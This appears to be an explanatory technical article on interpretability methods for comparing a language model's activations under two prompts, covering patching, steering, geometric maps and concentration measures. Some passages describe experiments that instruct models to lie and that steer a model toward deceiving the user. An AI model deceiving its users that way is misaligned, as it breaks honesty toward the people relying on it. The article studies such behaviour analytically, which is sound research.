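# Telling localised circuit changes from general activation shifts when a language model's prompt changes

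## What is being compared when two prompts produce different activations?

Comparing a language model's activations under two prompts is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by its internal computations. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into a prediction of the next word. A researcher runs the same model on two prompts that differ in a chosen way, such as a name or an instruction to lie, records the activations from both, and looks for the differences that explain the change in output. This is difficult because almost all the activations differ. Changing one word near the start of a prompt changes activations in every later layer, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with the answer.

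The activation change behind a difference in behaviour may run through a few identifiable parts of the network, or it may be a broad shift that many other prompt edits would also have caused. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the architecture and a few definitions.

### Why an early change reaches every later layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer's components are several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

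No component replaces the vector it works on. Each one computes an output and adds it to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any layer and position, therefore:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

where the embedding is the vector the token started with. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

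Suppose someone changes the fifth token of a prompt. Before the first layer, only the vector at position five differs. But at each position, an attention head takes a weighted mix of that position and the earlier ones, and standard attention gives every one of them some weight. After one layer, every position from the fifth onward has changed a little. The next layer's components take these changed vectors as input, so their outputs change too, and the same happens in each later layer. Positions one to four stay the same because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some heads and neurons do remove it.

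Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions. They found a tiny but nonzero change in activations in the early layers, which grew almost steadily with depth. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which of five kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's question) a model had received. Across 14 models, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time at every layer, compared with 21 per cent by chance. Activations nearly always differ between two prompts, so observing a difference provides very little information.

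### The difference vector

The basic quantity is the difference vector, which is the activation under prompt B minus the activation under prompt A at the same layer and a matching token position.

d = h(B) − h(A)

Here h can be the residual stream or the output of a single component. Because the stream is a sum, its difference vector d is the difference in the embeddings plus the difference in every earlier component's output. We can therefore see which components contributed to the change, though a component that contributes a lot to d may not have much influence on the answer.

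A single pair of prompts yields a messy d. If A asks for an honest reply about Paris and B asks for a lie about Paris, the vector mixes whatever the model computes about lying with the particular wording of the two instructions and the way both interact with Paris. The usual remedy is to collect many pairs and average:

mean d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Averaging the activation differences across many prompt pairs tends to cancel whatever varies randomly from pair to pair and keep whatever all the pairs share. The shared part can include unwanted differences. If every lying instruction is longer than its honest partner, or contains the word "false", the average includes the effect of the length or the word as well as the effect of lying. Adding more pairs of the same kind won't help, because they all have the same unwanted difference.

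### Matching the tokens

Finding "a matching token position" takes a good deal of practical work, because some names are one token long and others are three. If prompt B has one extra token near the start, its tenth token corresponds to the ninth token of A, and subtracting position by position compares, say, "the" with "store". The resulting difference mostly reflects the different words.

The cleanest solution is to allow only swaps that keep the number of tokens fixed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones of equal length, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models handle damaged input, applies this rule strictly. It leaves out edits that delete words or insert distracting ones, and drops any remaining pair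 whose token counts differ. This restriction makes many interesting edits hard to study. For example, an instruction to lie and an instruction to be honest will rarely have the same length unless someone writes them that way.

Other designs allow unequal prompts and compare activations only where the prompts clearly correspond. Usama and Chang put different system prompts before the same question and compared activations under each with activations under no system prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the final input token, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to answer. Using the final token works for prompts of any length, but it doesn't show where in the prompt the difference first arose.

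Two other methods try to match the whole sequence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts that follow a fixed template with labelled sections. It matches the labels and interpolates between them, so a token halfway through the "constraint" section of one prompt is paired with the token halfway through that section of the other. Paired tokens play roughly the same role but may be different words. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) instead pads each segment of the shorter prompt with filler tokens until the lengths match. Padding can itself change the model's answer, so the study discards examples in which the gap between the competing answers' logits exceeds 5 after padding. This removes the extreme cases, but padding may still have affected the remaining examples.

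None of these methods is neutral, and for instructions of natural length the final token is probably the safest place to start.

### Circuits, patching and steering

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Depending on the analysis, a unit can be a component, a neuron inside an MLP block, a coordinate of the residual stream, or a feature, meaning a direction or learned element that researchers take to stand for one concept. The choice of unit greatly changes the scale of the search. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set that would do.

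The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. A well-worn example uses these two prompts:

- Prompt A: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to"
- Prompt B: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to"

The natural next word is "John" after A and "Mary" after B. The researcher runs the model on B and stores its activations, then runs it on A and notes the output. The researcher then runs the model on A again, replacing one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the value stored from B. If the output shifts towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every head.

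To put a number on "leans towards", take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose (the figures are invented) that this is −3 under A, +3 under B and +1.5 in the patched run. Recovery is the share of the gap that the patch has closed:

recovery = (patched − A) / (B − A) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

Zhang and Nanda use this normalisation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. The value can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the output the wrong way, or exceed 1 if it overshoots. Recovery includes all of the patch's downstream effects, because a changed head alters the input to every later component. A later section discusses how this limits the method.

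Which components patching can find depends on what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the giver with Mary, as above, traces how the model tracks who receives the milk. Replacing the giver with Alice instead means no name occurs twice, so the same procedure picks out the components that detect a repeated name, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. A head that responds to the sentence being in English won't show up in either comparison, however important it is, because both prompts are in English.

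Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. It is closely related to patching. Replacing prompt A's residual stream with prompt B's at one layer and position is the same as adding the difference vector d = h(B) − h(A) to A's. A common form of steering averages the difference vectors from many pairs of prompts and adds the result, at a chosen strength, to a prompt outside those pairs. It therefore tests whether the difference transfers to other prompts, whereas a patch tests the difference only on the pair it came from.

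### Two readings, stated so that they could fail

On the localised reading, a few units account for the effect. Patching some small set of units alone, from B into A, should give recovery close to 1, while patching a random set of the same size should give almost none. Units downstream of the patch can still change, because they recompute their outputs from the altered stream, but they should not need to be patched themselves.

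If the prompt change causes a general activation shift, many units change, and they also change under an unrelated edit of similar length and position that lacks the property under study. If the original edit is an instruction to lie, the unrelated edit might be an instruction to write formally. No small set of units accounts for the effect, so patching more units should recover it gradually.

The readings disagree only about whether a small set of components is enough to produce the effect. Widespread change, including change that any edit would produce, is compatible with a localised cause. A difference vector can be the sum of a large part common to all edits and a small part specific to this one, and the small part may produce the effect. Results can also be mixed. For example, a handful of heads might recover 60 per cent of the effect, with the rest spread thinly across the network.

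In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a widespread change with a concentrated cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements under instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction at each layer that separates the model's average activation on true statements from its average on false ones. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers. They diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite by the late layers, which on its own would suggest a widespread change.

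The team then patched attention heads, copying average activations from the lying runs into the honest runs, with 20 lying instructions and up to 100 examples for each. Most heads had little or no effect on their own, but a handful in the middle layers had large effects. Patching the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the change in behaviour and much of the turning, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the turning and the lying have some common cause, which seems right, since the patch changed both. The random heads control for the number of heads patched but not for the topic of the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction to write formally would act through the same heads.

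### Spread, specificity and effect

The lying experiment raises three questions that are easy to confuse but need different evidence: how spread out the change is, whether it is specific to this edit, and whether it affects the output. Two runs are enough to measure spread. Testing specificity requires at least one more prompt, because comparing A with B can't show what some other edit would have done. Testing the effect on the output requires an intervention, such as a patch.

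The answers can combine in almost any way. An instruction to reply in French might change thousands of units in a pattern that no other edit produces, which would make the change widespread and specific. A few heads might respond strongly to every change of prompt, which would make the change concentrated but not specific. A change can also affect the output without being specific. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a set of stress tests for claims about the roles of attention heads, controls for this with patches between prompts that ask for the same computation in different words. If those patches move the output as much as patches between prompts that ask for different computations, the heads affect the output but are not specific to the computation in question.

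Li and Subramani found that the answers differed in this way across six tasks, from addition to school science questions, and five models. For each example they picked the 10 per cent of components with the highest attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching a component. They then kept the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. With one scoring method, this shared set made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit. On five of the six tasks, setting the shared components to zero clearly hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set of matching size and type. By the usual standards this is a good circuit, because it is small, consistent across examples and causally important. But zeroing the circuits of the other tasks hurt accuracy almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under the same scoring method and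 5.4 under a second one. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

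## How large is the change, and what form does it take?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured how far changing the prompt moves the activations in three language models and three vision-language models (which take images as well as text). They then asked what kind of geometric operation turns the activations under one prompt into those under the other. The kind of operation is more informative than the distance, because a change can be large for many reasons.

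### Size at each layer

For each of six datasets they ran between 1,000 and 1,920 texts or images under prompt A and again under prompt B. At each layer they stacked the final-token activations into two matrices, X(A) and X(B), with one row per text or image. The normalised change is then:

normalised change = ‖X(B) − X(A)‖² / ‖X(A)‖²

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. Each row of X(B) − X(A) is one difference vector, so the numerator is the sum of the rows' squared lengths. The denominator corrects for the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth as more components add their outputs to the residual stream.

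For pairs of open questions about different attributes, such as the topic of a story and its emotion, the ratio was between about 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and rose almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 at the top layer. The ratio compares squared lengths, so a value of 0.01 means that a typical difference vector is about a tenth as long as the activation, and a value of 1 means that it is just as long. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give a ratio of 2, so even at the top layer the two sets of activations usually point partly in the same direction.

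The early values are tiny partly because of where they are measured. In the text models, both prompts end with the same fixed tokens, so the final position starts identical in the two runs and any difference has to reach it through attention. Measuring at the changed words would presumably show a large difference from the start.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared six groups of prompt pairs. The examples below come from their collection of short emotional stories.

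| Prompt A | Prompt B | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | "What emotion does this text express?" | Largest |
| "What is the capital of France?" | "Does this text express joy?" | Largest |
| "What emotion does this text express?" | "Does this text express joy?" | Intermediate |
| "What topic is this text about?" | "What emotion does this text express?" | Intermediate |
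| "Is this about a career?" | "Does this text express joy?" | Intermediate |
| "Does this text express joy?" | "Does this text express sadness?" | Smallest |

The change is largest when prompt A has nothing to do with the text. A large change may therefore come mostly from the model stopping an irrelevant task, and much less from it starting the one under study. The answer format also seems to matter. Switching from an open question about emotion to a yes-or-no question about joy keeps the subject the same, but moves the activations at least as far as switching from topic to emotion. An effect of format is plausible at the final token, just before the answer begins.

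The size of an activation shift is also a poor guide to how much the prompt's meaning has changed. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) changed one to three words of a prompt, using either typing errors or synonyms. Across 11 models and five datasets, the typing errors usually moved the activations further than the synonyms did. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, since a misspelt word splits into different tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

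### Five ways to map one prompt onto another

To describe the form of the change, Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a single rule that takes a text's activation under A and predicts its activation under B. The rule has to be the same for every text. They tried five kinds of rule, in order of increasing freedom:

- Translation adds the same vector to every activation.
- Rotation with uniform scaling also turns or reflects the whole cloud of activations and enlarges or shrinks it by one factor.
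- Axis-wise scaling keeps that rotation but stretches each axis by its own factor.
- An affine map multiplies by any matrix and adds a vector, so each new coordinate can be a weighted mix of all the old ones.
- The nonlinear map is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

Each fit minimises the squared error between the predicted and actual activations under B. For translation, the best vector is again the mean difference vector, which is the average activation under B minus the average under A. The other fits start by subtracting each prompt's average activation. Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard method for aligning one set of points with another as closely as possible, gives the rotation, and least squares then gives the axis factors. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives the affine map, and gradient descent trains the network.

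A freer map can fit noise. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the affine matrix has nearly 17 million entries, far more than 1,920 stories can pin down. The remedy is five-fold cross-validation: the researchers divided the texts into five parts, fitted each map on four of them, measured its error on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Call the squared error on the held-out texts E(k) for map k, and E(0) when the activations under A stay as they are. Then:

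R²(k) = (E(0) − E(k)) / E(0)

increment(k) = R²(k) − R²(k−1)

In an invented example, E(0) is 100 and the five maps, in order, reduce it to 40, 32, 30, 18 and 17. The increments are 0.60, 0.08, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.01, leaving 0.17 unexplained. An increment can be negative if the freer map does worse on texts it was not fitted to.

For translation the score has a simple meaning. Leaving aside the small loss from testing on held-out texts:

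R²(translation) = ‖mean d‖² / mean of ‖d‖²

The translation share measures how much the texts' difference vectors agree. It equals 1 if every text has the same difference vector and 0 if the vectors cancel out completely.

### What each map explains

Translation explained the largest share of the change. It dominated the early layers and remained substantial in later ones, while the other maps contributed mainly in the middle and late layers. On average, the affine map added the second-largest increment, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added the least, in roughly equal amounts. Translation explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, an older model without instruction training, than in those of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

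The small gain from using a nonlinear map is weak evidence that the change is linear, because a network with 512 hidden units can't reproduce even every affine map between vectors with thousands of coordinates. Cheng and Kriegeskorte treat the network's score as a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could explain.

Explained variance also doesn't measure how the texts are positioned relative to one another. Under a prompt that asks for the number of people in a photograph, photographs with similar numbers should have similar activations. To test this, the researchers compared the distances between all pairs of items with the distances the task implies. They also computed a silhouette score, which is high when items with the same label form tight, well-separated clusters. On both measures, the affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement found under prompt B. Axis-wise scaling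 helped less. The nonlinear map did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling.

Translation could not have passed this test, because adding the same vector to every point doesn't change the distances between them. Rotating or uniformly resizing the cloud of points doesn't change how those distances rank. The finding is therefore that the task-specific arrangement depends on the smaller, more complicated part of the change, and the comparison with translation provides no further evidence for it.

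### Putting the mapped activations back into the model

The maps could describe the activations well without affecting the output, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested them causally. They ran the model under prompt A on held-out items, replaced the final-token activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model write an answer. For comparison, they repeated this with the real activation from prompt B. They then used a keyword check to score whether each answer addressed the attribute requested in prompt B and whether it was correct.

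Translation alone steered behaviour substantially. Each freer map brought the answers closer to the reference.

The printed examples suggest that the constant vector can shift the model's answer to a count but doesn't itself contain the count for each picture. In one set, prompt A asks LLaVA-OneVision-7B whether there are people in a photograph and prompt B asks how many. Translation at layer 22 changed "yes" to the same count as the reference in four of five photographs with people, and gave "two" instead of "10" in the fifth. For two photographs without people, the answer stayed "no". When prompt A was instead "What is the capital of France?", translation replaced "Paris" with "two" for nearly every photograph. Adding the rotation produced answers that varied with the picture, such as "zero", "four" and "five".

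Perhaps the constant vector makes the model answer with a number, but the number itself has to come from information about the picture that a question about people has already brought to the final token. A handful of examples can't establish this, and the effect varies between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, translation with the same people-and-counting prompts mostly produced longer versions of "yes, there are people".

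The experiment also replaces only one activation at one layer. Every other position still holds what the model computed under prompt A, so even the reference falls short of giving the model prompt B. All the prompts are zero-shot instructions, with no worked examples, so it is unknown whether a prompt with examples or a long conversation would give the same profile.

### Is a constant offset a general shift?

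The large translation share doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt caused a general shift. It means that most of the change is one vector added to everything, which can look as if the prompt moved the whole network without having any specific effect.

This conflates generality across texts with generality across prompt edits. The translation vector applies across texts for one pair of prompts, but a general shift would also appear after an unrelated edit. An instruction to name the emotion is the same for every story, so a signal that represented only that instruction would also appear as a constant offset. Cheng and Kriegeskorte label a pure mean shift "concept-vector / steering hypothesis", which is the hypothesis that the offset represents something specific.

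The six groups don't separate the two possibilities. The maps ranked in the same order by explained variance in every group, from the pair that only swaps joy for sadness to the pairs that begin with the capital of France. The translation share was large in every group, so finding a large share in a new case gives little reason to favour either possibility.

The researchers also refitted the maps using three rewordings of prompt B and tested how well the refitted maps predicted activations under the original wording. In Llama-3-8B, with the question about a story's emotion, they did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with a question about a picture's artistic style, this was true mainly of the deeper layers. Most of the change in late layers therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording. But an offset that appears whenever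 the question changes, whatever the new question is, would also survive rewording. A more informative test would measure how much of the change from topic to emotion can be explained by the offset from the topic question to some third question.

There is also evidence that wording alone can have an effect that is constant across inputs. Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates that asked for the same thing in different ways. In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for clearly more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. Part of this may be simply because some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, which changes what a natural next token would be. Still, the templates don't differ in anything most people would call a concept, and their effect was largely the same from question to question.

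So the translation share doesn't measure specificity or spread. A constant vector can lie almost entirely in a few coordinates or be spread over thousands, and the participation ratio (an effective count of the coordinates involved) distinguishes these cases.

### An upper bound on the effect

If the form of the change doesn't settle whether it matters, its size might. Liu and Chu give a mathematical argument for a link between size and effect. They treat the log probability of a chosen next token as a function of the hidden state h, the activation vector at some layer. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its slope there, so for two prompts whose hidden states differ by Δh:

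Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which log p changes with each coordinate of h. This dot product equals ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, with θ the angle between the two vectors. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, which gives the bound:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Liu and Chu computed both factors of the bound, ‖Δh‖ and the gradient, for pairs of templates with the same meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, on school science questions, ‖Δh‖ rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but too little to keep the bound from rising. They conclude that language models push the representations of prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes it hard to keep the outputs equal.

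The bound is looser than it looks. The derivation drops the higher-order terms of the expansion, which is safe only when Δh is small, and a difference of 70 may well not be small. The 70 is also a raw length, not corrected for the growth of the activations. And a high upper bound allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one.

Two further results are meant to connect the bound with behaviour. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, a measure of how often a change of template turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. But each family has only two or three members, too few to establish a trend. In the second experiment, the team overwrote the hidden state from one prompt with the hidden state from the other. For Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when the overwriting was done a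 quarter of the way up the model, to 1.06 halfway up and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way up. This shows that the difference between the hidden states matters. It doesn't prove the team's claim that the length of that difference, ‖Δh‖, causes the sensitivity, because overwriting also removes its direction. To isolate length, one would have to shrink the difference while keeping its direction, or replace it with an equally long vector that points elsewhere.

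### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested this directly by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as writing in capital letters, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector at layer 15 by subtracting the average activation on prompts that discourage the behaviour from the average on prompts that encourage it. They added the vector during new runs, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

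The size of the separation between the two sets of activations did not predict how easy a behaviour was to steer. The correlation between separation and score was −0.045 (p = 0.756), and separation accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variance in the scores. The rank correlation was −0.122, also indistinguishable from zero.

With 50 data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. The score measures how strongly the model shows a behaviour after steering, so a behaviour it shows anyway would score well even with a useless vector. The paper is also unclear about its predictor, describing it once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait expression. Bas and Novak didn't compare the vectors' directions, so they haven't tested their inference that direction matters far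 more than length, though it may be right.

The upper bound is compatible with finding no correlation between a change's length and its effect. In an invented example, two changes have the same gradient length, 0.1. The first has length 50 and a cosine of 0.02 with the gradient, so its effect is 0.1 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.1, well below its ceiling of 5. The second has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8, so its effect is 0.4, just below its ceiling of 0.5. The first change is ten times as long but has a quarter of the effect. If angles and gradients vary enough from one behaviour to the next, length can be uncorrelated with effect.

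The two studies also measure different outcomes. The bound concerns the next token after a small change, whereas steering can change activations a lot, and the judge scores a whole answer. Bas and Novak found that as steering gets stronger, trait expression rises and then falls, while coherence declines throughout, so a longer vector may overshoot the strength at which trait expression peaks.

If the difference and the gradient are both small, the bound rules out a large effect on the next token, at least as far as the approximation holds. But a large bound doesn't show that the effect is large.

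### When separation does predict steering

Other experiments have found a relation and help explain the null result. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The more steerable behaviours tended to have longer difference vectors. Their difference vectors also agreed more in direction, and their activations overlapped less along the line between the two averages. Braun measures agreement in direction as the average cosine between each difference vector and their mean, which is close to what the translation share captures.

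Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with six models and 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the squared length of the mean difference vector by the variance of the activations within the two sets. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as the rate at which the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. The evidence is correlational, and the setup favours length as a predictor. The vectors were not rescaled to a common length, so a longer one shifts the activations more at the same nominal strength.

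For 26 datasets on personality and attitudes, they also tested squared length alone. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.60 and 0.72 in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, but −0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used. The rank correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was higher, at 0.49, and dividing squared length by the variance raised the plain correlation to 0.70. This ratio had a higher plain correlation with steerability than squared length alone in five of the six models, so researchers who report the length of a difference vector should also report the variation around it.

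## How concentrated is the change, and in which units?

Two difference vectors can have the same length even if one is confined to ten units and the other is spread equally over a thousand. Several statistics measure this concentration, but they can rank the same changes in opposite orders, and most depend on which units the researcher counts.

### Measuring one difference vector

Let dᵢ be the change in unit i. For a neuron or a coordinate of the residual stream, dᵢ is a single number. For an attention head or MLP block, dᵢ² is the squared length of the change in its output. These squared lengths needn't add up to the squared length of the change in the residual stream, because the components' changes can reinforce or cancel one another.

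The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of the total squared change that comes from the k units that changed most:

top-k share = (sum of the k largest dᵢ²) / (sum of all dᵢ²)

The participation ratio needs no choice of k:

participation ratio = (Σ dᵢ²)² / Σ dᵢ⁴

If m units change by the same amount and the rest don't change at all, the ratio is m.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, runs from 0 when all units change equally to almost 1 when a single unit accounts for everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, write it as:

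Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎ / C) × (N − k + ½) / N

Here c₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest value, C is the sum of all the values and N is the number of units. Hurley and Rickard use the sizes of the coefficients, but the examples below use squared changes to match the other two measures.

Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures against six requirements, such as that moving size from a larger value to a smaller one should lower the score. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. The reciprocal of the participation ratio failed three, but these failures aren't much of a reason to avoid the ratio. Two arise because the ratio is a count, so it doubles if every unit is duplicated and stays the same if unchanged units are added. The third arises because Hurley and Rickard's test moves raw size between units, which alters the total squared change. Moving squared change from a larger unit to a smaller one, with the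 total fixed, always raises the ratio, as it should.

### An example with 1,000 units

Each change in this invented example has a total squared change of 10.

| Change | Top-10 share | Participation ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units change by 1 each | 100% | 10 | 0.99 |
| All 1,000 units change by 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten units change by 0.7, and the other 990 share the remaining 5.1 equally | 49% | about 41 | 0.48 |
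| The first change, measured in a random basis | about 8% | about 333 | about 0.64 |

The measures agree on the first two rows. In the third, just over half the squared change is spread evenly over 990 units, yet the participation ratio is 41 out of 1,000, which suggests a concentrated change. The ratio is low because fourth powers give large changes heavy weight. The 990 small changes supply about 1 per cent of the denominator, so their arrangement has almost no effect on the ratio.

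The change in the fourth row is more concentrated than the one in the third by the Gini coefficient, but less concentrated by the participation ratio. The third row's Gini coefficient also falls from 0.48 to 0.08 when it is computed from the sizes of the changes instead of their squares.

For this reason it's best to show the whole cumulative curve, which plots the running share of the total squared change as units are added from the largest change to the smallest. In the third row, it takes 30 units to reach half of the total and 806 to reach 90 per cent. If 41 units had changed equally and the rest not at all, the participation ratio would be practically the same, but it would take 21 units to reach half and 37 to reach 90 per cent.

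### Concentration depends on the basis

The fourth row describes the same change as the first, but along 1,000 new perpendicular axes chosen at random. The change has the same length, so the total is still 10. Each new axis mixes all the old ones, and the new coordinates roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. For such a curve, the mean fourth power is three times the square of the mean square, here 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. The participation ratio is therefore 10² / (1,000 × 0.0003), or about 333.

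Choosing a different basis can also make a spread-out change look concentrated. Any difference vector has a participation ratio of 1 in a basis with an axis pointing along it. Similarly, Hurley and Rickard mention a method for separating mixed signals that first transforms them into a domain where they are sparse. A steady musical note, for instance, is spread across every sample of a recording but only a few frequencies. A researcher who chooses the basis after seeing the change can make it look as concentrated as they like, so the choice needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

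MLP neurons have such a reason, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Attention heads are also separate parts of the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream have a weaker claim. Before each attention or MLP block in Llama and Qwen models, a normalisation step called RMSNorm rescales the stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as:

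RMSNorm(h) = √n × h / ‖h‖

where n is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The full version also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but the next weight matrix can absorb it. The step therefore depends on the stream's length and not on the axes. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same outputs with a completely different participation ratio.

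### Many units, one direction

A change can involve every neuron and still lie along a single direction. If 200 prompt pairs all produce the pattern in the second row of the table, at different strengths, each difference vector has a participation ratio of 1,000, but one direction describes all 200. If ten prompt pairs each change only one neuron, and a different one each time, each vector has a participation ratio of 1, but it takes ten directions to describe the set.

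To count directions, stack the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σⱼ measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures most of them. The effective rank is the participation ratio of these values:

effective rank = (Σ σⱼ²)² / Σ σⱼ⁴

*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses this formula for weight matrices. Unlike the earlier measures, effective rank doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the basis doesn't change the singular values. A cumulative curve is useful here too. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) plots the share of variance explained by the first k directions and counts how many are needed to reach a threshold such as 98 per cent.

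Studies of activations usually subtract the average vector first, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) does. For difference vectors, this removes the shift that all the prompts share, which may be what is being studied. Suppose the shared shift has a squared length of 9, and the individual prompts vary around it by 1 in total, spread evenly over 50 other directions. With enough prompts, the effective rank is about 1.2 before subtracting the average and 50 afterwards. Both numbers are correct, but the second leaves out 90 per cent of the squared change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's count of the dimensions that take part in aligning two prompts, which was lowest in Llama 3, also comes from data with the average subtracted.

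A small number of prompts also keeps the rank low. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that with N examples, the rank of the centred data can't exceed N − 1. Twenty unrelated difference vectors of equal length in a space of 4,096 dimensions will have an effective rank close to 20, which is about the maximum for 20 vectors, even though it is far below 4,096. Braun looks at the average cosine between the difference vectors and their mean, and also at how widely those cosines vary, which can reveal disagreement between prompts that the average hides.

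Comparing the dimensionality of the activations under each prompt is a different measurement. *In Machina N400* (2025) did this in the model Phi-2 for sentences that break semantic expectations and for ordinary control sentences. The largest early gap was 1.9 dimensions, at layer 5, and the gap closed at layer 12. Equal dimensionality doesn't show that the two sets of activations have become alike, because adding the same vector to every activation in a set leaves its dimensionality unchanged.

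### A few coordinates with enormous values

Language models often have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of around 2,600 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. These large values occur in only two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break.

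Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's removes most of a massive activation, because its value hardly depends on the input. But the remainder can still outweigh the changes in all the other coordinates. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest had a standard deviation of 83.0. The ordinary coordinates that the team checked had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected squared difference between two unrelated texts is twice the squared standard deviation, so the two massive coordinates would contribute about 39,800 and 13,800. If the other 4,094 coordinates each had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would contribute about 2,000 in total. Two coordinates would then make up around 96 per cent of the squared change, and the participation ratio would be below 2. This is only a rough guide, because two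 versions of one prompt should differ less than two unrelated texts.

Such a result would be weaker evidence of a localised change than it looks, because the variation in these coordinates barely affects the model's performance. When Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed the massive values at their averages, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) stayed at 5.47, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks went from 68.95 to 68.94 per cent. Setting the same values to zero ruined its performance, so the model evidently needs these values to be present but doesn't need them to vary.

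*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the last layer of GPT-2 small, where activation variance has a participation ratio of 1.4. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, so the model depends on hundreds of directions that contribute little to the total variance.

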